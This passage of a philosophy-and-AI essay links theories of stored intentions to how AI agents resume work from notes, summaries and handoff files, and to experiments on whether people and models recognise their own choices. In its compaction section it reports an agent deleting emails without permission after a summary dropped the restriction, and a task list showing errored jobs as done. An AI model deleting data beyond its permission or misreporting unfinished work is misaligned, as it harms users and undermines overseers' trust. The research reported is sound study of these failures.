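A step recorded without its reason is also hard to adapt. If someone has written "book the Station Hotel" and the hotel is full, they need to know whether they chose it for the early train or the low price. Bratman's traveller could choose between a cab and a bus because he knew what the journey was for. Someone who no longer knows a plan's purpose can still follow its next step, but the plan gives them little help with planning anything else, and guiding further planning is part of what makes something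 an intention.

Writing down the reasons solves much of this. If the note also mentions the mouldy deliveries in March and May, the owner can judge whether they still matter. If he thinks they do, he is acting on those reasons, and it makes little difference whether he or the previous owner wrote them down. Notes of reasons are rarely complete, though, because people leave out whatever seems obvious at the time. Whoever wrote the note may not have mentioned that a cousin had just opened a bakery next door.

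### Otto's notebook

All this assumes that a written plan lies outside the agent. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives an argument that could be used to deny this. In its example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He and Inga each hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and decide to go. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook.

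In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto has the address written in his notebook. They say Otto believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory, because the entry does for him what a memory does for her. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and that it can play this role from outside the body. If the same is true of intentions, a person could have a persisting intention that exists mostly on paper.

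In Clark and Chalmers's story, Otto keeps the plan to go to the museum in his head and only the address in his notebook. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, retells the story so that Otto's notes also remind him that he is going to the museum, and this is the version that bears on stored plans. Clark and Chalmers allow for this possibility when they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs about those meals, and perhaps even a desire.

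Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They wrote these conditions for beliefs, and some fit plans better than others do.

Constant availability requires more for a plan than for a belief. Otto needs his belief about where the museum is only when he wants to know, and then he can look it up. But if "museum on Thursday" exists only in his notebook, nothing may prompt him to look on Thursday morning unless he has an alarm or a habit of checking the day's page. An intention also affects earlier decisions. Inga will turn down a lunch on Thursday because she is going to the museum. For Otto's entry to have the same effect, he must check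 the notebook before he accepts any invitation. Some people do use their diaries this way, but the man with "sign up for Tai Chi" in his phone probably doesn't use his phone like that.

The easy-access condition applies to plans with less trouble. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. A short gap doesn't destroy a plan either, although it can do more harm if it comes just when the agent has to act. The entry also has to make sense when Otto finds it, and a note such as "M. re thing, Fri" may be useless even if it is on the first page.

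Clark and Chalmers doubt one of their four conditions, past endorsement, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the argument, lists only the other three. Past endorsement seems more important for plans than for beliefs, since Otto's notebook can contain ideas he never adopted, such as "Lisbon in spring?", alongside things he decided to do.

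It may also be too weak. If Otto drops his plan over coffee and forgets to cross it out, he will accept it again the next morning. He still believes an out-of-date address, although falsely, but he no longer intends to carry out a plan he has cancelled. It would be strange if he could regain the intention just by forgetting that he changed his mind, though a defender could say that he does. It seems better to require that he endorsed the plan and hasn't dropped it since, which he can't be sure of from his notebook unless he always records his changes of mind.

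The remaining option is automatic acceptance, which Clark and Chalmers call endorsement. They mean only that Otto trusts what he reads without scrutiny, much as Inga trusts a clear memory. This is enough for a belief, since anyone who accepts that the museum is on 53rd Street believes it. But when Otto reads about a plan, he could accept either that he decided to go to the museum or that he is going.

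### Learning about a plan and adopting it

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) uses an example to distinguish a list that guides action from one that records it. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

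A reader can't tell from the words alone whether a note states a plan or records a past action. Otto might read "museum, Thursday" as a plan and go, or as a record of last week's visit and stay at home. If he confuses the two, he will repeat things he has already done or fail to do things he planned.

Anscombe adds that the list is related to the shopping in the same way whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. His own list expresses his intention, whereas his wife's is more like an order. So he can take direction from a list, and correct his shopping by it, even when it doesn't express his own intention. If he finds a list in his pocket and can't remember where it came from, he may be able to follow it perfectly without knowing which kind it is.

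Suppose the handwriting proves that it is his own. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) helps explain why that isn't enough. Moran distinguishes two ways a person can ask what she intends. She can treat it as a question about her psychology and look for evidence, as a biographer might, or she can treat it as a question about what to do and answer it by making up her mind. Someone who learns of her attitude only from evidence, for example because a therapist pointed it out, may know that she has it and still feel no commitment to it.

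When the woman who lost a week reads her card, she can conclude that she decided to leave the choir and that she probably still leans somewhat toward leaving. But she can still sensibly ask whether to leave. If she intended to leave, she would regard that question as closed, and evidence that it is closed for her is not enough to close it.

In a passage that Ferrero quotes, Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he is next near a table, he finds that the resolution is now "no more than a memory of an idea". He remembers it perfectly well, but unlike a locked door, it will keep him away from the table only if he still stands by it. Ferrero also quotes Moran's remark that anyone who can bind himself must recognise that he can "always unbind" himself.

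The gambler can still use the evidence. If his record shows that his resolutions fail by midnight, he would be wise to leave his wallet at home. The contrast is also less sharp in practice, since a person can read a note and adopt the plan in what feels like a single step, as Otto may do throughout the day. But for an entry to work as Otto's intention, he has to take the matter as settled when he reads it, not just believe that he once settled it.

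Otto also has to be able to refuse an entry that seems wrong to him, as he must with any plan that is to count as his own. Clark and Chalmers want him to accept entries automatically, so that the notebook resembles memory. He can meet both demands if he normally acts on entries without scrutiny but stays alert to any that look out of character.

### Objections to the notebook argument

The most common objection is what Clark calls the "Otto 2-step". On this view, Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about the street only when he reads it. Clark replies that we could describe Inga in the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra step complicates the explanation for no benefit. The step is just as unnecessary for Otto, who uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her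 memory.

The reply is weaker for plans, because people often do take two steps, reading the plan and then deciding whether to follow it. Someone who reads "museum, Thursday", looks out at the rain and decides whether to go has treated the entry as a suggestion. If she simply reaches for her umbrella, saying she has made a new decision does seem to add an unnecessary step. Whether the objection succeeds against a stored plan therefore depends on how its reader habitually uses such entries, and may vary from one day to the next.

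Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that ink on paper has meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning in their own right. Clark answers that a person can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and those circles also have their meaning by convention. Keith Butler objects that Otto's brain, not his notebook, always makes the final decisions. Clark replies that the same test, applied inside the head, would exclude Inga's long-term memory from her mind, because it doesn't make her decisions either.

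Butler's point seems stronger against intentions, which are supposed to control conduct and not merely inform it. But the diner's intention doesn't settle what she does either. It stays dormant until the bells ring, and she can still drop it. The relevant difference is that hearing the bells is enough to prompt her to act, whereas Otto has to open his notebook first.

Gertler accepts that the notebook and the beliefs stored in Otto's brain have the same status, but concludes that neither is, strictly speaking, part of his mind. Suppose Otto's twin has mistakenly written that the museum is on 51st Street, but misreads it as 53rd. He will walk to the same place as Otto. What he has written affects where he goes only through what he consciously thinks at the time. She argues that only such conscious states belong to the mind.

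Clark and Chalmers think this would reduce the self to a bundle of passing states with nothing uniting them. Gertler replies that a common cause can unite them without being part of the bundle, as a factory unites the cars it makes. Her conclusion is harder to accept for intentions. It implies that the diner has no intention about lunch while she works at her desk, even though her plan would still lead her to refuse another invitation without much thought. Anyone who finds the planning theory plausible has good reason to resist this.

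Two of Gertler's other cases are more troubling for extended intentions. In one, an evil demon controls the beliefs of a woman called Elsa. He is always there, his messages reach her without effort, and she can't help accepting them. Elsa once willingly handed him control of her thoughts, so in a way he meets the fourth condition too. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to say that the demon is then part of Elsa's mind. If he fed her plans instead of beliefs, that answer would be very hard to accept. The demon has taken away her ability to reject anything, so the four conditions can't be enough to make a plan her own.

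In the other case, Otto shares a notebook with his twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. Gertler objects that the brothers would then literally share beliefs, and neither would have special access to his own. Clark answers a similar worry by saying that private access to one's memories may just be an accident of how brains work.

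Sharing a notebook causes another problem for plans. Both brothers can use an entry about the museum's address, but suppose they find "dentist, Tuesday at three". An intention is normally an intention to do something oneself, so if the entry counts as each brother's intention, both will turn up for one appointment. To know whose plan it is, they need to know who made it, or at least whom it was for, and the notebook doesn't contain that unless one of them wrote it down.

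### When people trust or disown their own notes

Clark discusses a more practical worry from Kim Sterelny, that other people can tamper with a notebook. Sterelny argues that signals inside the body have evolved to be reliable, but that a person has to check what she perceives because many other creatures have an interest in deceiving her. Clark agrees that notes are open to tampering, but replies that people don't check everything they perceive. Where they don't, he thinks the case for treating outside resources as part of the mind is still open.

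In Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), Leonard tampers with his own notes. He can't form new memories, so he hunts his wife's killer using notes, captioned Polaroids and tattoos. Clark thinks these could count among Leonard's beliefs. Late in the film, an acquaintance, Teddy, tells him that Leonard had already killed the attacker and forgotten it. Leonard doesn't want to accept this, so he writes a warning on Teddy's photograph not to believe him and records Teddy's number plate as a clue to the killer. Later, with no memory of having done this, he follows the clue and shoots Teddy.

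By then the plate number is tattooed on Leonard's thigh, so he can't mislay it, and he accepts it without question. But he never believed that the number belonged to his wife's killer, so the tattoo fails the condition of past endorsement as a belief. It seems to meet that condition as a plan, because he did choose to set himself on Teddy's trail.

Even so, the later Leonard doesn't carry out that plan the way the diner carries out hers. He shoots Teddy because he thinks Teddy killed his wife, which his earlier self had no grounds to believe. Ferrero would call this manipulation, since the earlier Leonard gets his way by introducing a consideration unrelated to his own reasons. Nefsky and Tenenbaum can agree, since a forged clue is one of the strange routes from intention to action that they set aside. Finding the killer is Leonard's own aim by any reasonable standard, but he approves of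 Teddy as the target because his earlier self deceived him.

Clive Wearing, an English musician, by contrast rejected what he had written. In 1985 a brain infection left him with a memory span of seconds. His wife, Deborah, says on Radiolab that he was given a bedside diary and encouraged to write in it. He wrote that he was awake for the first time, and a minute later wrote it again, with an instruction to ignore the last entry. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, describes hundreds of almost identical pages in which Wearing crossed out or contradicted what he had just written. In a documentary filmed the year after he fell ill, Deborah showed him an entry and asked if it was in his handwriting. He said that it was, "but I know nothing about it at all".

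Wearing's diary contained hardly any plans, so it can't show how he would have treated one. It does show that someone can know he wrote something and still refuse to stand by it. His notes were close at hand and he had meant every word, but he didn't accept them when he read them. Sacks says that other people with amnesia who find their own writing in a diary usually infer, sensibly, that they must have been doing something they can't recall. They learn about their past from evidence, which is the position Moran describes, but Wearing wouldn't make even that inference.

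Some of what guided him had never depended on notes. Twenty years later he could find his own way to the dining room, although Sacks reports that he was lost if he stopped to think on the way. He also went on loving his wife. In the early years, she would get home from a visit to find many messages on her answering machine, left minutes apart, each asking her to come as if he had never rung before. He seems to have formed the intention to phone her anew each time, since he couldn't have been keeping to a plan, and it was the same each time because he still cared about her.

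## How an AI agent stores a plan and resumes it

Developers of AI agents face the note-writer's problem at every new session. How well the new session continues the work depends largely on what the earlier session stored and in what form.

### One job in two sessions

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200 tables from an old database to a new one, and the agent copies them one by one. After a few dozen tables the copies begin to fail, and the agent discovers that they work again if it moves fewer rows at a time. It must use the smaller batches for all the remaining tables. Later it starts a copy that will run for hours and writes a note to a file before its session ends.

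When the copy finishes, the software starts a new session whose context contains the developer's standing instructions, a message that the copy is done, and the note. The model reads these and requests the next table, with the smaller batch size.

If the note leaves out which table comes next, the new session can find out by comparing the two databases. If it leaves out the batch size, the new session will probably use the default and run into the same failures. But suppose the user asked at the start that nobody touch the payroll tables until she approved it. If neither the note nor the standing instructions include this request, the new session has no way to discover it.

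### Full histories and automatic summaries

The most complete record an agent can store is the full history of requests, commands and results. It includes the batch size, the failures that led to it, and the user's remark about payroll.

But histories soon outgrow a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs on two current tests of coding agents average several hundred thousand tokens each, more than many models can take in.

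Even a full history can leave out some of the agent's reasoning. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and standard chat interfaces discard it between turns, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. If the agent decided while reasoning to leave the three largest tables until last, but never mentioned this in a message or a command, the stored history may not include that decision.

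Most coding tools therefore use what developers call compaction. According to Salle and colleagues, the software typically waits until the context is 90 to 95 per cent full, asks the model to summarize its work so far, discards the context and continues from the summary. This happens in the middle of a job, so an agent may restart from a written record several times in one session.

The model has to write the summary before it knows what the rest of the job will require. *KVMem* (2026) sets out the difficulty formally. Write C(*H*) for the summary of a history *H*. Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

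C(*H*₁) = C(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

In *H*₁, every remaining table might need the smaller batch size, while in *H*₂ only one unusually large table needed it. If both summaries read "reduced batch size after failures", an agent resuming with only the summary can't tell which happened. It also can't easily tell that anything is missing, because errors in a summary don't show from the summary alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026). A later summary made from an earlier one loses still more.

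In practice, summaries keep goals and progress much better than they keep restrictions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but gave no permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the restriction. Restating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes ignored an instruction it had just read.

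In broader tests, the summaries kept only 17 per cent of such restrictions on average. When Wang and colleagues had the software list the restrictions separately and attach the list to the summary, more than 90 per cent remained.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer jobs. They had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet summarizing more often made no measurable difference to the scores of two models with million-token context windows. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agents' progress stayed on disk, where they could reread it, while the rules existed only in the context.

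On Bratman's theory, an intention rules out options as well as prompting action. The agent in the inbox test continued the same activity but did not keep its original plan, because "delete these emails" is a different plan from "suggest deletions and wait".

One remedy is to summarize but also keep the full history in a file. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes information that has to be in the context from information that an agent can look up when needed. Salle and colleagues tried saving the history this way and found no improvement over ordinary summaries. One model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse at replicating research papers, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38. This is probably because a saved history helps only if the agent looks in it at the right moment, and an agent that has lost a restriction has nothing to prompt it to look.

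### Plan files and notes

A plan file lists the steps of a job and the status of each. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the plan is a short index linked to longer records of goals, dependencies and decisions. The software adds the latest index to the context before every request to the model, and the agent opens the longer records when it needs them. Unlike Otto, who needed something to prompt him to open his notebook, this agent always has the index in its context.

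An agent starting a new session can see what to do next from a list of 200 tables with 140 ticked off. But the list has no obvious place for the batch size or the reasons behind any decision. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes the same gap for an agent that manages research records. The agent can read its files at the start of a session to learn what they contain, but not why it organized them that way. The paper's solution is for the agent to keep a log of its decisions and reasons, adding a few lines each session.

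The ticks may also be wrong. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe a shared task list that their company's agents use to hand work to one another. Of 16 jobs handed over in one workspace, three had ended in errors, and the list showed all three as done. The system marked a job done whenever the agent working on it stopped, whatever the reason.

In a free-form note, the agent decides what to keep. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for operating ordinary desktop software that uses both notes and summaries. In an invoice job, the automatic summary lists the PDF export as pending, while the agent uses its own note to carry the overdue total from the spreadsheet to the report. The developers also instruct the model to distinguish in its summaries between having issued an export command and having seen the saved file, which should prevent it from marking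 some unfinished steps as done. The system keeps the full record separately so that someone can check the work afterwards.

An agent with the whole job in its context has trouble judging what a new session will need to be told. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends that the user have the agent write a handoff file for a session that will have none of the conversation. The user then tests the file by starting such a session and asking it what is done, what decision is holding up the work and what to check next. If the user has to fill in part of an answer, the file is incomplete. The guide adds that these files routinely omit rejected approaches, which the new session then proposes again.

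### Can a note replace the history?

Hunt and colleagues compared different records in a simulated version of the table migration. A small language model migrated 10, 50 or 200 tables, found the batch-size setting partway through, started a long job and stopped. When it resumed, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables it had migrated, the next table and the setting. A run succeeded only if all four were right. The table shows how many of the 20 runs succeeded for each combination of record and migration length.

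| What the model had when it resumed | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note, contents chosen by the agent | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note, written from a list of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Vague note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent chose what to put in the note, Hunt and colleagues told it only that the reader wouldn't have access to the conversation. For the more structured note, they also told it which four facts the reader would need. The vague note was just "waiting for the migration job to finish".

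In 17 of the 19 failures at 200 tables, the model got the identifier, the next table and the setting right but left the number of migrated tables blank because its note didn't include it. Of the other two answers, one had the wrong count and the scoring software couldn't read the other.

The fall from 20 to 1 is less alarming than it looks, because the pilot tested whether the model could report four facts, not whether it could continue the work. A session that knows the next table and the batch size can continue the migration, and in a real job it could count the finished tables in the new database. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) sets out a test that measures separately whether an agent knows what was done and whether it can continue the work. In one of its simulations, an agent takes over customer orders after its predecessor has updated an address. The scoring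 covers both whether the new agent recognizes that the update happened and whether it avoids repeating it.

Still, the agent could just as easily have been missing a fact it couldn't look up, such as the restriction on payroll, instead of the count. The list of facts solved the problem because Hunt and colleagues knew in advance what they would ask. Someone running a real migration can list the obvious facts, but people keep notes partly because they don't know yet what will matter. Real work may also depend on facts that are harder to write down than four short entries.

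The pilot was also small. It used one model, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 84 per cent. At 200 tables, the prompt for resuming was 639 tokens long with the structured note and 8,308 with the full history. But when Hunt and colleagues included the tokens used to write the note, the total was higher with the note (10,978) than with the full history (9,401). The note might reduce the total if the agent resumed from it several times, which they didn't test.

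### What lasts without a record

Even if the agent writes nothing down, the migrated tables in the new database preserve part of its work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how well a successor can continue from this kind of evidence. They interrupted coding agents at set points in 75 tasks and had other agents take over, either with only the half-finished code or with some record of the earlier work as well. Depending on the model, a record reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 59 per cent and the amount of text the successor had to read by 42 to 63 per cent. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on how many tasks the successors solved. Successors without a record could evidently work out a good deal from the code, but they took longer.

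The trained model usually stays the same as well. It tends to handle a migration as it did before, so an agent that runs into the same failures in a new session may well choose the same batch size. A lasting tendency produces the same decision again, as it did with Clive Wearing's phone messages.

It is less clear whether a model can retain a choice it has not expressed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this within a single conversation by showing two models ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

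Shkolnikov argues that no run had its own choice for the model to report. When a standard language model's trained parameters are fixed, its internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Every run had the same text up to that point, including the word "DONE", which his software had inserted. So if one run later gives option 3 and another gives option 7, the difference must have arisen afterwards. A model could have settled on the same option in every run, but then its answers should have clustered on that option.

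The models could keep to a secret choice when it was written in their context. When the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the software instead let a model pick an option and added that choice to the history, the model's later answers favoured it in about 99 per cent of cases.

The experiment gave the models no chance to reason before "DONE" appeared. A model that reasons privately might well pick an option in its reasoning, but it could use that choice later only if the software kept the reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues examined this with Hangman, in which a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters.

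They begin with a proof that a host can't play properly if it has only the visible conversation to go on. Such a host draws its reply *y* from a probability distribution π that depends on the conversation so far, *H*, and the latest guess, *x*:

*y*ₜ ~ π( · | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ )

The secret word doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the board shows _ A _ E, and GAME and CAKE both fit everything so far. If the player guesses M, the right reply is yes for GAME and no for CAKE. But the host's probabilities are the same in either case, so it can't be sure of giving the right reply in both. It could improvise and still end up with a word that fits all its answers, but it wouldn't have been thinking of that word from the start.

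To test models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using the revealed word and four others that normally also fit the board. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed and hadn't given the word away earlier.

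Four models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when the software discarded their reasoning after each turn, and in 82 to 98 per cent when it kept the reasoning. They passed in 76 to 100 per cent when the software had them rewrite a short private notepad every turn and then put it back into the context. Four existing memory systems reached at most 14 per cent, because they are good at retrieving what someone said in the conversation and nobody had said the word.

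Even with the notepad, one model passed only 18 per cent of its runs on a second task, in which it played a patient with a hidden illness. That model had a strong tendency to reveal the illness.

Neither study included a break between sessions, but the effect of one is fairly clear. If a model can't carry an unrecorded choice from one turn to the next, it can't carry it into a new session, which lacks even the earlier conversation. The model's general tendencies persist between sessions, but nothing specific to the earlier run does unless something stores it. Besides any notes, the new database stores part of the migration, and a developer could save the model's reasoning or internal state, or train the model further on records of the run.

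If a new session receives the complete text of the earlier one, including the reasoning, the same model will in principle return to the state it was in when the earlier session stopped. A person who rereads her diary doesn't get back the state of mind in which she wrote it, and a model that resumes from a short note doesn't get its earlier state back either. The note puts the model in a new state, and the same words in the same place would have had the same effect if someone else had written them.

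## Whether people and models can tell their own choices from inserted ones

A model may still be able to tell its own words from someone else's, because another author's plan might be in an unfamiliar style or recommend something the model rarely chooses. Within a single session, the model's internal state may also carry traces of what it was about to write. Researchers have tested both possibilities, partly with a method psychologists devised for people.

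### Reasons for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter gave the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

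Participants pointed out the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The total rises to at most 26 per cent when every other sign of noticing is counted, including what participants said in interviews afterwards. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

People's explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident for swapped faces as for faces they had chosen. Some explanations must have been invented on the spot, which psychologists call confabulation. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Other explanations only made sense for the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. Johansson and colleagues named the whole effect choice blindness.

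Forgetting doesn't seem to explain choice blindness. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale and later showed them some of their ratings raised or lowered by three points. The participants missed the change in about 41 per cent of these trials. But when the experimenters said they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating in only 3 per cent of trials.

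People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews had ruled out participants being afraid to mention that something odd was going on. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues doubt this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once. When they were later told about the swaps and asked to pick out the affected pairs, they found 84 per cent of them and picked few unaffected pairs by mistake.

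Ten people in that experiment never objected. Nine of them later said they had thought the swapped pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures even when the participants reported nothing.

These participants could notice a swap more easily because they had five seconds to look at each picture and there was no sleight of hand. It is also easier to doubt a computer than a card trick, since anyone can press the wrong key. So the results don't establish what the people in 2005 noticed, but they do show that failing to report a swap is poor evidence of failing to notice it. Whether or not the participants noticed, an observer who had only their explanations could easily have concluded that they had made choices they hadn't.

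### The same trick on raters and language models

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped some of the choices made by 50 people doing this kind of rating online. Each person compared twenty pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked for their reasons.

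Raters objected to 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One rater who did not object had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Raters' reasons matched the swapped-in answer in only 21 per cent of cases and the original one in about 35 per cent, and most of the rest were too vague to match either. As in the face experiment, people who accepted the swap often kept some of their original preference.

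Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of answers each. A model first said which answer was better and why, and then received one of three messages:

- In the misattribution condition, the message calmly said that the model had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.
- In the pressure condition, it reported the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.
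- In the control condition, it reported the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Most models were good at correcting a false report of what they had chosen. Nine accepted it in no more than 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six did so in between 4 and 33 per cent. But under pressure, the median model gave up its choice in about 91 per cent of trials. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two.

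These good scores are weak evidence of self-knowledge, however, because the model's first answer was still in its context and it only had to read it. To find out how much that mattered, Wu repeated the test with models that had given only their choice in the first turn, without reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although its choice was still there to read. Six models stayed nearly perfect. Wu concludes that some models match the new message against their earlier reasoning superficially, while others go back and check.

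These percentages don't show that models know their own choices better than people do, because the raters had to rely on memory while the models had a written record. The two groups also faced different kinds of deception. A fairer test would change the models' written record.

### Text inserted into a model's own turn

A prefill is text that developers insert into a model's current or earlier turns and that the model didn't generate there. For example, they might start an answer with "The best option is" and let the model finish the sentence. These words then appear in the context as the model's own.

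Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell their own choices from inserted ones. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and phrased each question seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text, usually arguing for the option the model normally rejects, as either reasoning that broke off in mid-sentence, the first 25 words or so of the answer, or a complete answer in an earlier turn.

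They counted a model as resisting the insertion if its final answer went against the inserted text. They counted it as detecting the insertion if it answered "not me" instead of "me" when they asked afterwards whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output.

With altered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6 per cent at detection. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for spotting inserted text and one for leaving genuine text alone, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Opus 4.5 never disowned genuine text in these tests, which means that it spotted about 35 per cent of the insertions:

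(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

It resisted 48.6 per cent of the time. Detection depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues asked. With their most explicit prompting, Opus 4.5 spotted 95 per cent of the altered reasoning, but warning models in advance also produced more false alarms.

It would be natural to expect a model to resist an insertion because it has detected it. But across all the models, places of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 would mean no linear relationship at all. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

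| Where the inserted text was | Detected it but went along | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The low correlation is across models and test conditions, so it doesn't rule out a connection in individual cases. For altered reasoning, the figures imply that Opus 4.5 resisted roughly two-thirds of the insertions it detected and fewer than two-fifths of those it missed. But detection may not have led to resistance, because the model was asked about authorship after it answered, and contradicting its supposed reasoning gives a model an extra clue that the reasoning wasn't its own.

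Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on which option the text supported. For every model, the odds of going against the text were between 6.5 and 32 times as high when the text supported the option the model normally rejected as when it supported the model's usual choice. Models seem to return to their usual preferences whether or not they classify the text as someone else's.

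Models sometimes judge authorship by clues that have little to do with it. On records of coding work, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 did well on coding records but hardly better than chance on ordinary conversations, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In one case, Opus 4.5 said that GPT-5.2's messages weren't its own and cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in them.

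In most of these tests, someone asked the model who had written the text. Wang and colleagues also replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and simply asked models to continue. They almost never objected. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted, even though several other models could pick out replaced turns better than chance when asked. (Whether an inserted history changes what an agent goes on to pursue is a separate question.)

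A model can therefore carry information about authorship that never appears in its ordinary work. These experiments recorded only what the models wrote, so they can't show what form that information takes.

### How a model processes its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They measured how spread out these probabilities are, using a quantity called entropy:

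*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, and the sum runs over every token the model could produce. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

Five models from different companies answered the same twenty prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was strongest when the text appeared in the model's own turn. It was practically absent in the smallest models and in a model trained only to predict text, with no assistant training. In models trained in several stages, it appeared after the first stage of assistant training.

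Part of the explanation is that a model's own text doesn't surprise it much. The surprise of a token, *S*, is −log of the probability the model gave it beforehand. If a model produces its own text by sampling from its probabilities, *S* is on average equal to *H*. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and found that the next entropy, *H*′, roughly followed this rule:

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

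Because *a* is positive, a token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chats, where the model therefore grows more certain even when each token is exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also found an internal pattern that tracks surprise, and when they pushed the model's internal state towards high surprise, its entropy rose.

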